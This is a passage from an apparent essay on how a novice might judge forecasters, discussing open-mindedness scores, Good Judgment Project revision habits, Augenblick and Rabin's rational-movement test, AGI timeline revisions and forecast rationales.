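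A forecaster one standard deviation higher on AOT but equal on everything else would have a Brier score about 0.005 better. The typical forecaster scored around 0.36. Even at the favorable end of the interval, the improvement would be only about 0.01. One standard deviation of fluid intelligence was associated with an improvement of about 0.02.

This is compatible with a simple correlation of −0.10. The correlation shows what a novice learns from someone's AOT score alone, while the regression coefficient shows what the score adds once she also knows the person's intelligence, knowledge and pattern of revision.

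One reason AOT could lose its separate association with accuracy is that it overlaps with intelligence. In Haran and colleagues' first study, AOT correlated at 0.30 with a reasoning test in which the obvious answer is wrong. Suppose AOT correlates that strongly with intelligence among GJP volunteers, and intelligence correlates with accuracy at 0.22. Then AOT would correlate with accuracy at about 0.07 (0.30 × 0.22) even if it did nothing to improve accuracy itself. That would explain most of the observed correlation of 0.10.

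The other possibility is that AOT does improve accuracy, but through behavior that the regression holds constant. Atanasov and colleagues found that people with higher AOT scores revised their forecasts more often. If open-mindedness makes forecasters revise more often, and revising makes them more accurate, then comparing people who revise equally often leaves out that benefit. People with more political knowledge also revised more often. Political knowledge had a correlation of −0.22 with standardized Brier scores, but its coefficient in the same regression was practically zero.

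The regression can't separate these explanations. Its sample also left out people who had revised their forecasts on fewer than ten questions, who may have included some of the least open-minded volunteers. But a novice who already knows how able a forecaster is and how he revises his predictions would learn almost nothing more about his accuracy from his answers to an AOT questionnaire.

### What the questionnaire measures

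The statements on the short scale describe how people should think, not what respondents did when they were last proved wrong. UBC Sauder's guide to the scale, *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, describes it as a measure of whether people believe that this way of thinking is good. Under Baron's definition, the scale is meant to measure that belief. Baron and Streicher (2021), in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, treat AOT as a set of standards for thinking and the questionnaires as measures of how far people endorse them.

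A novice, however, wants to know whether people live up to the standards they endorse. Haran and colleagues' experiments suggest that they do to some extent. The correlation of 0.25 between AOT and the number of looks means that, of two participants, the one with the higher AOT score looked more often about 58% of the time. Those participants had little reason to misrepresent themselves, but a public expert who knew that someone was using the scale to decide whom to trust could easily give answers that earn a high score.

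The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak, who have worked on longer versions of the scale, object to some of the wording. When a statement recommends revising one's beliefs, a secular respondent may think of opinions about facts, while a religious respondent may think of her faith. Four of the seven statements on the short scale contain the word "beliefs", so a devout forecaster could get a low score and still change her forecast of the oil price as readily as anyone else.

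Baron and Streicher report that several versions of the questionnaire give similar results, including in how scores correlate with political commitments. This makes it less likely that a few badly worded statements produce all the findings. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since different versions can share a flaw.

Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin raised a more serious problem. They found that the left-right divide over human-caused climate change was wider among Americans who scored higher on AOT. If high scorers followed the evidence, they should have disagreed less.

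One possible explanation is that people gather information from sources they already trust. Two people who read widely in different places can end up further apart than two who read little. Something similar happened on a small scale in the football study, where people who collected more facts did worse when the facts were misleading. People may also sincerely endorse a standard but fail to apply it when a question touches their political identity.

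Other evidence is more favorable to AOT. PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* describes a survey of 682 American adults. AOT correlates with political liberalism at around 0.35, so the researchers wanted to separate the two. They reached the conclusion in the headline, but a survey taken at one time can't show that AOT protects against extremism. The survey also doesn't contradict Kahan and Corbin, because avoiding extreme politics is different from agreeing about a disputed fact.

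GJP's data can't show whether AOT helps on divisive subjects, because the tournament had few of them. Atanasov and colleagues note that a change of leader in Zimbabwe probably provoked little political feeling among forecasters who mostly lived in the United States. The correlation of −0.10 comes mostly from questions of that kind, on which forecasters had little reason to resist changing their minds.

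## Do frequent, small revisions mark an accurate forecaster?

GJP recorded every change its volunteers made to their forecasts, so researchers could study how people changed their minds without having to ask them. Mellers and colleagues found that volunteers who revised more often were more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues later found that the size of the revisions predicted accuracy better than their frequency.

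The main sample was 515 volunteers who had revised a forecast on at least ten questions. They worked alone and could not see anyone else's probabilities. Together they answered 481 questions from all four seasons. The average volunteer answered 113 and revised a forecast on 43 of them.

### Measuring a change of mind

Atanasov and colleagues give the example of a forecaster estimating the chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. The forecaster starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%.

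Update frequency is the number of distinct forecasts, including the first. Re-entering the same number doesn't count, so her frequency is 3. Update magnitude is the average size of her revisions. She moved by 20 percentage points and then by 36, so her magnitude is 28 points. Confirmation propensity is the share of her forecasts that repeat the previous number. One of her four did, so her propensity is 25%.

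The average volunteer made 2.0 forecasts per question, an initial forecast and one revision. The average revision was 20 points, and 19% of forecasts were confirmations.

Measuring forecasters' revision habits and accuracy on the same questions would be misleading, because when events take a surprising turn, people make large revisions and get bad scores whatever their skill. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a similar pattern on the forecasting website Metaculus. Predictions were less accurate on questions where they had moved more, with a correlation of 0.262. This result compares questions rather than forecasters, and hard questions probably cause both the movement and the errors.

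Atanasov and colleagues therefore split each volunteer's questions at random into two halves, measured revision habits on one half and accuracy on the other, then swapped the halves. They did this with 50 random splits and reported the median result.

People's updating habits were very stable. The correlation between a person's update frequency on one half and on the other was 0.98. The corresponding correlations were 0.79 for update magnitude and 0.75 for accuracy.

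### How strongly the habits predict accuracy

Across the two halves, standardized Brier scores (lower is better) correlated at −0.32 with how often volunteers revised their forecasts and at 0.45 with how large the revisions were, so those who revised often and in small steps tended to be more accurate. For the novice, these correlations correspond to the 60% and 65% chances given earlier.

The two habits overlap only a little, with a correlation of −0.26, so knowing both helps predict accuracy. A regression on all three measures, plus whether the volunteer had received training, accounted for 28% of the variation in accuracy. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, or a 68% chance of picking the better of two forecasters.

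In the regression, going from 1.1 forecasts per question to 2.8 improves the predicted Brier score of an untrained but otherwise average volunteer from 0.39 to 0.33. Going from 31-point steps to 10-point steps improves it by the same amount.

How often people confirm a forecast without changing it is a much weaker marker of accuracy. Its simple correlation with Brier scores was only 0.04. People who confirmed often also tended to revise often, and frequent revision was associated with better accuracy. Among people who revised equally often and by equal amounts, those who confirmed more were slightly less accurate, but the difference between confirming 1% and 37% of the time was only 0.02 on the Brier score. A novice therefore learns very little about an expert's accuracy just from hearing the expert repeat last year's number.

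Atanasov and colleagues also divided the volunteers into four groups at the median frequency, 1.6 forecasts per question, and the median step, 19 points.

| Revisions | Volunteers | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
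| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

On yes/no questions, someone who always put 62% on the right answer would score about 0.29, and someone who always put 54% on it would score about 0.43. Discrimination accounts for 0.119 of the 0.140-point gap between the best and worst groups, and calibration accounts for the rest.

Superforecasters revised even more often and in smaller steps. The 175 in the study made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample, and changed their forecasts by 11 points on average instead of 20. Their figures come from the seasons after they had earned the title, when all of them had received training and worked in teams, so some of the difference may come from the training and teamwork.

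### Good first estimates and later improvement

Small revisions and frequent revisions are both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. To find out where each advantage came from, Atanasov and colleagues scored first and last forecasts separately, then scored the forecasts from each third of the time a question was open. The table shows the change in standardized Brier score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each habit. Negative numbers mean better accuracy.

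| Forecasts scored | More frequent revisions | Larger revisions |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Last forecast | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| First third of the question's life | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Middle third | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Final third | −0.12 | 0.00 |

Forecasters who revised often were no more accurate than others at first, but became more accurate than them as the question went on. Those who made small revisions were more accurate from the start, but had lost that advantage by the final third of the question's duration.

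A made-up example shows why an accurate first estimate leads to small revisions. Anna and Ben forecast a question whose answer turns out to be "yes". Anna says 70%, then 80%, then 90%, spending equal time at each, and her average Brier score is 0.09. Ben says 30%, then 60%, then 90%, on the same schedule, and his average is 0.44. Ben's revisions are three times as large as Anna's because he started further from 90%. If he had revised by 10 points each time, as she did, he would have ended at 50% with an average score of 0.73, so his large revisions were the right response to a bad first estimate.

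A small revision is also a sign that the forecaster trusts her earlier number. In GJP that trust was usually justified, so small revisions were a sign of accuracy. In other settings they may not be. According to *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information* (2025), AI language models often make small revisions because they update too cautiously, and they fall short of human reference forecasts.

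Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, studied how much the starting point matters for language models' forecasts. They gave seven models four levels of evidence, from none to a full briefing, on 40 questions with known answers, and measured how fast each model's probability for the correct answer rose from level to level.

A model that starts at 90% has only ten points left to gain, so it can't show much improvement however well it uses evidence. Jenkins and Cardei prove that if a forecast never moves away from the truth, the slope of its fitted line can't exceed 0.4 times its initial distance from the truth. The slope is therefore at most 4 points per level for a forecast that starts at 90%, and 20 points per level for one that starts at 50%.

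With the error of the first forecast held constant, the link between early movement toward the truth and the final score roughly tripled. An accurate first forecast leaves less room for improvement, but it doesn't always lead to smaller revisions. On two sets of questions, the models with worse first forecasts moved more, and on a third set they moved less. These results are exploratory because they cover only seven models, but they suggest that the size of a revision is weak evidence of skill at updating unless one knows how good the first estimate was.

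The two habits also went with different traits. Frequent revisers logged in more, answered more questions and clicked on more news links. Volunteers who revised in small steps scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence but did not put in more visible effort. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov compares the frequent revisers to Aesop's tortoise and those who revised in small steps to the hare. The best forecasters combined the strengths of both groups.

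Frequent revisers do better partly because their last forecast on a question tends to be more recent and can use more news. But when Atanasov and colleagues adjusted for how far the question had run, forecasts by frequent revisers were still about 0.1 standard deviations better. GJP's daily scoring also rewarded people for keeping their forecasts up to date.

### Would smaller steps have helped?

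If small revisions made forecasts more accurate, shrinking people's revisions should improve their scores. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by simulation. They kept each volunteer's first forecast, multiplied every later revision by a fixed factor and scored the resulting forecast.

In the Assad example, the actual forecasts were 25%, 45% and 9%. With revisions 30% larger, they become 25%, 51% and about 4%. With revisions 30% smaller, they become 25%, 39% and about 14%.

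Shrinking everyone's revisions made the scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging the revisions by 20 to 30% improved the scores by only 0.3%. Of the individual volunteers, 65% would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones, while no adjustment would have helped the remaining 10%. Even those who made small revisions would have improved by 0.7% on average with larger ones.

Choosing volunteers who revised in small steps made far more difference than adjusting the steps. Their last forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for those who revised in large steps, an improvement of about a quarter. Adjusting the steps improved scores by 0.3%.

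Unless a forecast hits 0% or 100%, the simulated last forecast depends only on the actual first and last forecasts, because the ups and downs in between cancel out. The simulation can therefore show that people ended too close to where they began, but not whether they revised too much along the way. A separate test against a Bayesian standard suggests that many people did revise too much.

Small revisions are therefore a sign of skill, but a forecaster who deliberately keeps revisions small will probably become less accurate. GJP's training led its volunteers to make smaller revisions without telling them to. It taught them to start from the frequency of similar past cases and to average conflicting sources, which may have improved their first estimates.

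Frequent, small revisions would also be easy to fake. Someone who has decided to move from 20% to 40% could enter 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% on four successive days. She would look like a careful forecaster who updates often, but if 40% was right, her forecasts would be worse than if she had moved there at once. GJP's volunteers had no reason to do this, since nobody was judging them by the size of their revisions.

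### Where the pattern is weaker

Among superforecasters, the size of revisions predicted accuracy as well as it did in the main sample. The link between revision frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker than in the main sample and not statistically significant. With only 175 superforecasters, the true link could be just as strong as in the main sample or absent. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that extra revisions bring diminishing returns and might eventually do harm. Someone who revises once per question is probably responding to real news, while someone who revises ten times may be reacting to noise.

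The kind of question matters more for anyone interested in AI catastrophe. About 92% of GJP's questions depended on timing, usually on whether something would happen before a deadline. Of those that could end in either the status quo or a change, 77% ended in the status quo.

A forecaster can do well on such questions by lowering her estimate as the deadline approaches. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within 100 days and, as long as it hasn't happened yet, is equally likely to happen on any day. If nothing has happened after 50 days, the chance has fallen to about 11%, and after 75 days to about 5%. A forecaster who follows this decline will make frequent, small revisions and get a good score in most cases, even without any insight into the subject.

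To check whether this explained their results, Atanasov and colleagues looked separately at the questions that ended in a change or didn't depend on timing. Only 165 volunteers had answered enough of them. Frequent revisers were still more accurate, by nearly the same margin as on the other questions. But the coefficient for step size fell from 0.087 to 0.028, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. They write in the main text that step size was significant in every such check, but this result, reported in the appendix, is an exception.

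A catastrophe would be a change from the status quo, and it is unclear from GJP's data whether small steps predict accuracy on the questions most like that. I think this is the most important weakness in the evidence on small steps. The comparison is imperfect, because this group of questions also includes some without a deadline, such as who would win an election.

The result also depends on the choice of sample. The coefficient for step size was 0.098 among people who had revised on at least ten questions, 0.057 with a minimum of two questions, and 0.067 with a minimum of twenty. The direction was the same in every sample, but the headline result uses the sample with the largest of the four coefficients the paper reports.

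Atanasov and colleagues warn against applying the findings where large shifts are common. In a clinical drug trial, for instance, the public may hear nothing for two years and then learn the result in one announcement. A good forecaster should make one large revision that day. The researchers doubt that they got their results because world politics is calm, since the tournament included the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, but they would like to see a test in a more volatile setting.

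Fildes and colleagues found the opposite pattern in business forecasting. When experts adjusted a statistical model's output, small adjustments made the forecasts worse and large ones made them better. Some of those experts may have made small changes mainly to show that they were paying attention. An expert with an audience may have the same motive, which GJP's volunteers mostly lacked.

### Later evidence

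Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of GJP and sells forecasts and training, used a contest on its public website to test the value of revising forecasts. *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate* (Karvetski, 2022) analyzed 20,517 forecasts by 2,274 people on 25 questions about politics, the economy, COVID-19 and other current events. The contest accompanied a book by the psychologist Adam Grant on the benefits of rethinking, and the company sent entrants weekly tips that included advice to update often.

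People who made one forecast on a question had an average Brier score of 0.46. Those who revised once had 0.33, and further revisions brought smaller gains. This comparison favors revisers because they had later news. Karvetski therefore compared first forecasts with revised forecasts that other people made on the same question on the same day. The revised forecasts still scored better, 0.278 versus 0.362.

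People who return to a question may simply be better forecasters. Karvetski repeated the comparison using only newcomers to the website and found a larger gap, 0.220 against 0.367. This removes differences in experience on the site, but a newcomer who returns to a question may still be more interested in it, or more able, than one who doesn't.

He also compared people's original and revised forecasts in 1,921 cases where someone revised within 30 days. The revised forecasts were more accurate on average, and the gains were largest for same-day revisions. Comments on the website suggest that some people had misread the question or entered their forecast incorrectly, some had changed their minds after reading other people's forecasts, and some had done more research.

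The white paper can't separate these reasons for improvement. Entrants could see other people's opinions, so part of the gain may come from moving toward the crowd. Revised forecasts by different people on the same day were also closer together than first forecasts were, which could have happened because people copied each other or because they had found the same evidence.

In the same contest, 584 entrants completed a ten-question survey. Those who more often chose answers that Grant associates with a "preacher", someone who defends sacred beliefs, revised less often and were less accurate. The correlation with accuracy was only 0.12, about as weak as AOT's in GJP. In the white paper, Karvetski did not examine step size, the stronger of GJP's two markers.

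*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found stronger correlations in a new analysis of GJP's data. It covered 990 cases, each one forecaster in one season, and included only people who had also forecast in the season before and who wrote explanations for some of their forecasts. Step size correlated with accuracy at 0.57, and the number of forecasts per question at 0.52. A novice choosing between two forecasters would have a 69% chance of picking the better one by step size and a 67% chance by number of forecasts per question.

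Karvetski and colleagues' results probably overstate how well frequent, small revisions predict accuracy. They measured habits and accuracy in the same season and on the same questions. They also multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions that person answered. An above-average forecaster therefore got a higher score for answering more questions, and frequent revisers tended to answer more. The study isn't an independent replication either, because its data come from the same tournament as the original study.

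When Karvetski and colleagues predicted how well a single forecast would do against the crowd, the correlation was 0.13 for the forecaster's typical step size and 0.09 for their number of forecasts per question. Most of the drop from the correlations across forecasters comes from luck. Someone who chooses an adviser by these habits can expect to benefit over many questions, but on any one question the adviser with the better habits will often do worse.

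## How much should a rational forecast move?

GJP's most accurate volunteers revised in small steps, but most volunteers would have scored slightly better with larger ones. Probability theory provides a standard for judging whether someone revises too much, and an observer can apply it without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw.

A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and is waiting for a safety study. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the study will raise her forecast to 28% and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 4%. The average is 0.25 × 28 + 0.75 × 4 = 10, which matches her current forecast. If the average were 15, she would have reason to raise her forecast to 15% before seeing the study.

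### The expected amount of movement

The economists Augenblick and Rabin use this rule to work out how far a forecast should move in total (*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, 2019; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2021). They measure movement as the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

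The proof takes two lines of algebra. Let p be a forecaster's probability today and q her next one. She doesn't know q yet, but its expected value is p.

- The expected squared revision is the average of (q − p)², which equals the average of q² minus p².
- The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q). Since q averages p, this also equals the average of q² minus p².

The same is true of every later revision, so the totals are also equal. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so a forecaster who starts at p should expect total movement of p(1 − p), including the final jump to 0% or 100%.

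Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who forecasts whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin shows tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it shows heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

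The forecaster in the earlier example about Bashar al-Assad also started at 25%. She moved to 45%, then to 9%, and if Assad is still president at the deadline, she ends at 0%. The squares of these moves are 0.04, 0.1296 and 0.0081, which add up to about 0.178, close to the expected 0.1875. If Assad had lost office, the last move would have been 91 points and the total about 1.0, more than five times the expected amount.

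Neither total would show whether she is rational. The coin forecaster makes no mistakes, yet her movement is always either a third or five thirds of the expected amount. Two bad revisions can also add up to the expected amount by chance.

Very large movement on one question can still be suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational person's forecast starts at 50%, its movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. A forecaster would have to make more than fifty revisions of 20 points each to exceed that threshold. No similar test exists for too little movement, because a rational forecast can move toward the right answer in tiny steps.

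A proper test needs many questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the starting uncertainties should add up to at least 3. That takes 16 questions if the forecaster starts at 25% on each, or 34 if she starts at 10%.

### Did GJP's volunteers move too much?

Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on 3,408 GJP forecasters and 291 events. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, and 64% of the forecasters had more movement than the standard allows. The excess was a fairly stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with that in the other half. Careless entries are an unlikely explanation, since forecasts near 50% would typically have had to be off by about 13 points to produce the excess.

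By comparison, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, and a baseball website's algorithm for predicting winners moved 7% too little. Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to wage expectations from a national survey in *How Much Can I Make?* and found more than five times the rational amount of movement, so GJP's volunteers came much closer to the rational amount than the survey's respondents did.

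Atanasov and colleagues used the same standard in an appendix. They subtracted the initial uncertainty from the movement on each question, so zero is ideal. They then split the volunteers into groups at the median and averaged the results within each group.

| Volunteers | Average excess movement |
|---|---|
| Small revisions | 0.006 |
| Large revisions | 0.074 |
| Frequent revisions | 0.024 |
| Infrequent revisions | 0.044 |

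For a question that starts at 25%, an excess of 0.074 is about 40% of the expected movement, and an excess of 0.006 is about 3%. Only the small-step group's excess was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The contrast between small and large steps is partly built in, because a large revision raises both measures. The small-step group's result is more informative, because an excess near zero instead of well below it suggests that the group's members weren't too stubborn.

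Forecasts may move too much because people overreact to news or because they forget part of what they knew before. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster who gives her earlier belief 95% of its proper weight at each step ends up with 14% too much movement. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most political news is probably weak evidence.

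An overconfident first forecast has the same effect. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to events that happen 20% of the time and never revises before the outcome. Her movement averages 0.18, nearly four times the 0.0475 that a rational forecaster at 5% should expect, although she hasn't overreacted to anything. GJP's large-step volunteers had worse first forecasts, which could explain part of their excess movement.

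The earlier simulation favored larger revisions, but it ignored the ups and downs along the way, so it doesn't contradict these results. Suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, and then to 50% before the event happens. Her movement is 0.47, more than twice the expected 0.21, yet she would have scored better if she had ended further above her starting point. Many volunteers may have overreacted to single pieces of news while learning too little from all the news together.

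### Small steps near zero

A forecaster who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% should expect total movement of 0.09. One who puts it at 0.1% should expect about 0.001, about a ninetieth as much. A forecast of 0.1% can't fall by many percentage points, and only extraordinary news would justify a large rise. The same applies in reverse to someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe. A novice who trusted forecasters for revising in small steps would therefore tend to favor those with the most extreme views, whatever their reasons.

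Log-odds remove this bias. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, a forecaster multiplies her odds by the strength of the evidence. Evidence that is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't should triple everyone's odds, which raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount, about 1.1.

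| Starting forecast | Forecast after the evidence | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

These five people interpret the evidence identically, but the one who starts at 10% moves 75 times as many percentage points as the one who starts at 0.1%.

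Log-odds give a lot of weight to changes between tiny probabilities. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is a change of 2.3 in log-odds, slightly more than a rise from 10% to 50%. Few people can tell such tiny probabilities apart, so much of the movement near zero may be noise. The theorem also doesn't hold for squared changes in log-odds, which become infinite when the forecast reaches 0% or 100%. The theorem is therefore the better way to judge a person's total movement over many questions, though log-odds work better for comparing how two people responded to the same news.

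There are few questions about AI catastrophe on which to test forecasters. By the rule of thumb, testing a forecaster who says 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent questions on which her first forecast was that low.

A very large rise is still informative. A rational forecaster at 0.1% has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%, because otherwise the average of her later forecasts would be above 0.1%. If an expert makes that move, either something happened that should have seemed very unlikely to her, or her first number was too low. A move from 10% to 50% is less surprising, since a rational forecaster can have up to a 20% chance of making it.

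### Why a forecast can drift in one direction

A rational forecast can drift steadily downward, because the rule only requires that the forecaster's later forecasts average out to today's. It allows a high chance of a small fall and a low chance of a large rise. Some people take a steady drift as a sign of poor judgment, arguing that if everyone can see that a forecast will be lower next year, the forecaster should lower it now. But the fall is only likely, and today's forecast already accounts for the possible rise.

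Questions with a deadline often have this pattern. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and the risk is the same each year until it happens. The annual risk is then about 1.05%. If the first year passes without a catastrophe, the forecast should fall to 9.05%. After five such years it should be 5.1%, and after nine it should be 1.05%.

The forecaster can predict this path, but she has no reason to start lower than 10%, because that is the average of her possible forecasts a year later: a 98.95% chance of being at 9.05% and a 1.05% chance of being at 100%. If all ten years are quiet, her total movement is 0.001, far below the expected 0.09. Nearly all the expected movement comes from the one case in ten where the catastrophe happens and her forecast jumps to 100%.

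A forecast about catastrophe by 2100 should fall in the same way, only more slowly. If an expert still says 10% after a decade without a catastrophe, alarming developments or a change of mind must have offset the passage of time. How much her forecast should fall depends on when she expects the danger. If she thinks nearly all the risk comes after 2040, getting through the 2030s without a catastrophe should barely lower it. A forecast for "the next ten years" need not fall as time passes, because its deadline keeps moving.

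Drift can also be rational without a deadline. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks it probably isn't coming, so she should expect most new evidence to be reassuring. The safety study, for example, had a 75% chance of lowering her forecast.

Updating too slowly can look like responding to evidence that arrives gradually. A forecaster who should drop from 10% to 4% at once might instead lower her forecast by one point a month for six months, which cuts her measured movement from 0.0036 to 0.0006. On a single question, an observer can't distinguish her from someone who received six small pieces of good news. Over many questions, an observer could detect the delay from her calibration, because events would happen less often than her intermediate forecasts implied.

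### Revisions of AI timelines

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks how individual forecasters have revised their public predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive. They generally moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. Almost all of them moved to later dates in 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to earlier ones again.

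The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is part of this pattern. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that his colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again and somewhat more confidence in them.

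The medians alone can't show whether a shift of a year and a half in three months was too much, because dates have no fixed scale like the 0 to 1 of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however jumpy, could be the likely path of some rational forecaster. An observer also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was, because for a rational forecaster the expected squared movement of the average date equals the expected fall in its variance (the square of the standard deviation).

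Suppose, for illustration, that the dates are averages and the forecaster's standard deviation was four years. Her variance was then 16. A shift of 1.5 years, squared, is 2.25, or 14% of the total squared movement she should expect before the milestone arrives. If her standard deviation was 1.5 years, the same shift would equal the whole expected total. Published medians are even harder to judge, because the rule applies to averages, and a median can drift predictably even when the average doesn't.

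One way around this is to turn the date into a yes/no question. Kokotajlo's new median implies a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028. If he had previously put that chance at 35%, the revision would add 0.0225 to an expected total of about 0.23, so a single move of that size would be unremarkable.

Some of the revision came from a change of method. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists as one reason a switch to a new version of a measure by METR, an organization that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Under the theorem, such changes count as movement even if nothing has happened in the world, and so do second thoughts. In a comment on the same update, another forecaster corrected his account of his own position and added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

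The change of direction between 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence of overreaction, because rational forecasts sometimes reverse and the forecasters were all responding to much the same AI releases. Ten people who move together on the same news provide little more evidence about how people update than one person does.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* also suggests that rational forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise. That is too strict for both dates and probabilities. If a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year and the median is four years away, each year without it pushes the median one year later. The passing of time alone only makes dates later, so it could explain part of the move toward later dates in 2025 but not the move toward earlier dates in 2026.

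The Forecasting Research Institute's panel surveys provide less data on how individuals update. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported the first new answers to a question that the panel had originally answered in summer 2025, so the record for that question contains at most one revision per person. A panel median can also stay the same when individual forecasts change. If three people's forecasts go from 5%, 10% and 20% to 20%, 10% and 5% respectively, two of them have moved by 15 points, but the median is still 10%.

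Panel members will have a reason to revise soon, when their shorter-range forecasts can be checked against results. When they answered, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert about 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The groups differed more about when AI would reach eight hours, which the Forecasting Research Institute puts at 2030 for the median expert and 2028 for the median superforecaster. If the 2026 result surprises a panelist, her later dates should also move, and an observer could check whether they do.

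How often forecasters update matters little here. The AI Futures Project plans to publish revisions every quarter, while the panel waited most of a year to repeat its question. Augenblick and Rabin's standard applies to both, because it holds even when an observer sees only some of a person's forecasts. A yearly report hides reversals, which lowers the measured movement, but it also merges small steps in the same direction into one large step, which raises it. For a rational forecaster, the two effects cancel out on average.

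The medians on Metaculus have a different problem. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that a group forecast can change just because different people are taking part. Suppose three people forecast AGI for 2030, 2035 and 2040, and two newcomers say 2029 and 2031. The median moves from 2035 to 2031, although nobody has changed their mind.

A crowd's revisions can still be a rough benchmark for an individual's. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) compares AI models' revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd after the same news. It doesn't use the final outcomes because an outcome can't show whether a revision was justified when the forecaster made it. If the evidence supports 60% and the event happens, someone who moved to 100% gets a better score than someone who correctly said 60%. A novice could similarly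 compare an expert's revision after a major AI release with the crowd's, preferably in log-odds. But the crowd may be wrong, so an expert who moves further may be overreacting or may have understood the news better.

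## Can accuracy be read from a forecaster's written reasons?

Few experts publish enough probabilities for anyone to study how they update, but many publish their reasons. If accurate forecasters explain their forecasts differently from less accurate ones, a novice could look for that difference in an expert's essays or interviews.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) opens with two rationales (written reasons for a forecast) from a 2019 tournament. The question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September of that year. One forecaster wrote that Kim goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

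The first forecaster was guessing at a leader's state of mind. The second had begun to form a comparison class, a set of similar past cases used to estimate how often an event happens. The question covered about 100 days, and five periods of that length had passed without a launch since the end of 2017. One standard rule for such short records adds one imaginary period with a launch and one without, which gives one launch in seven periods, or 14%. A forecaster who also counted 2017 would start with a higher estimate, so choosing the comparison class still takes judgment.

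Karvetski and colleagues expected people who reason like the second forecaster to be more accurate over many questions. They grant that real insight into an unusual leader will sometimes produce a better forecast than a crude comparison class.

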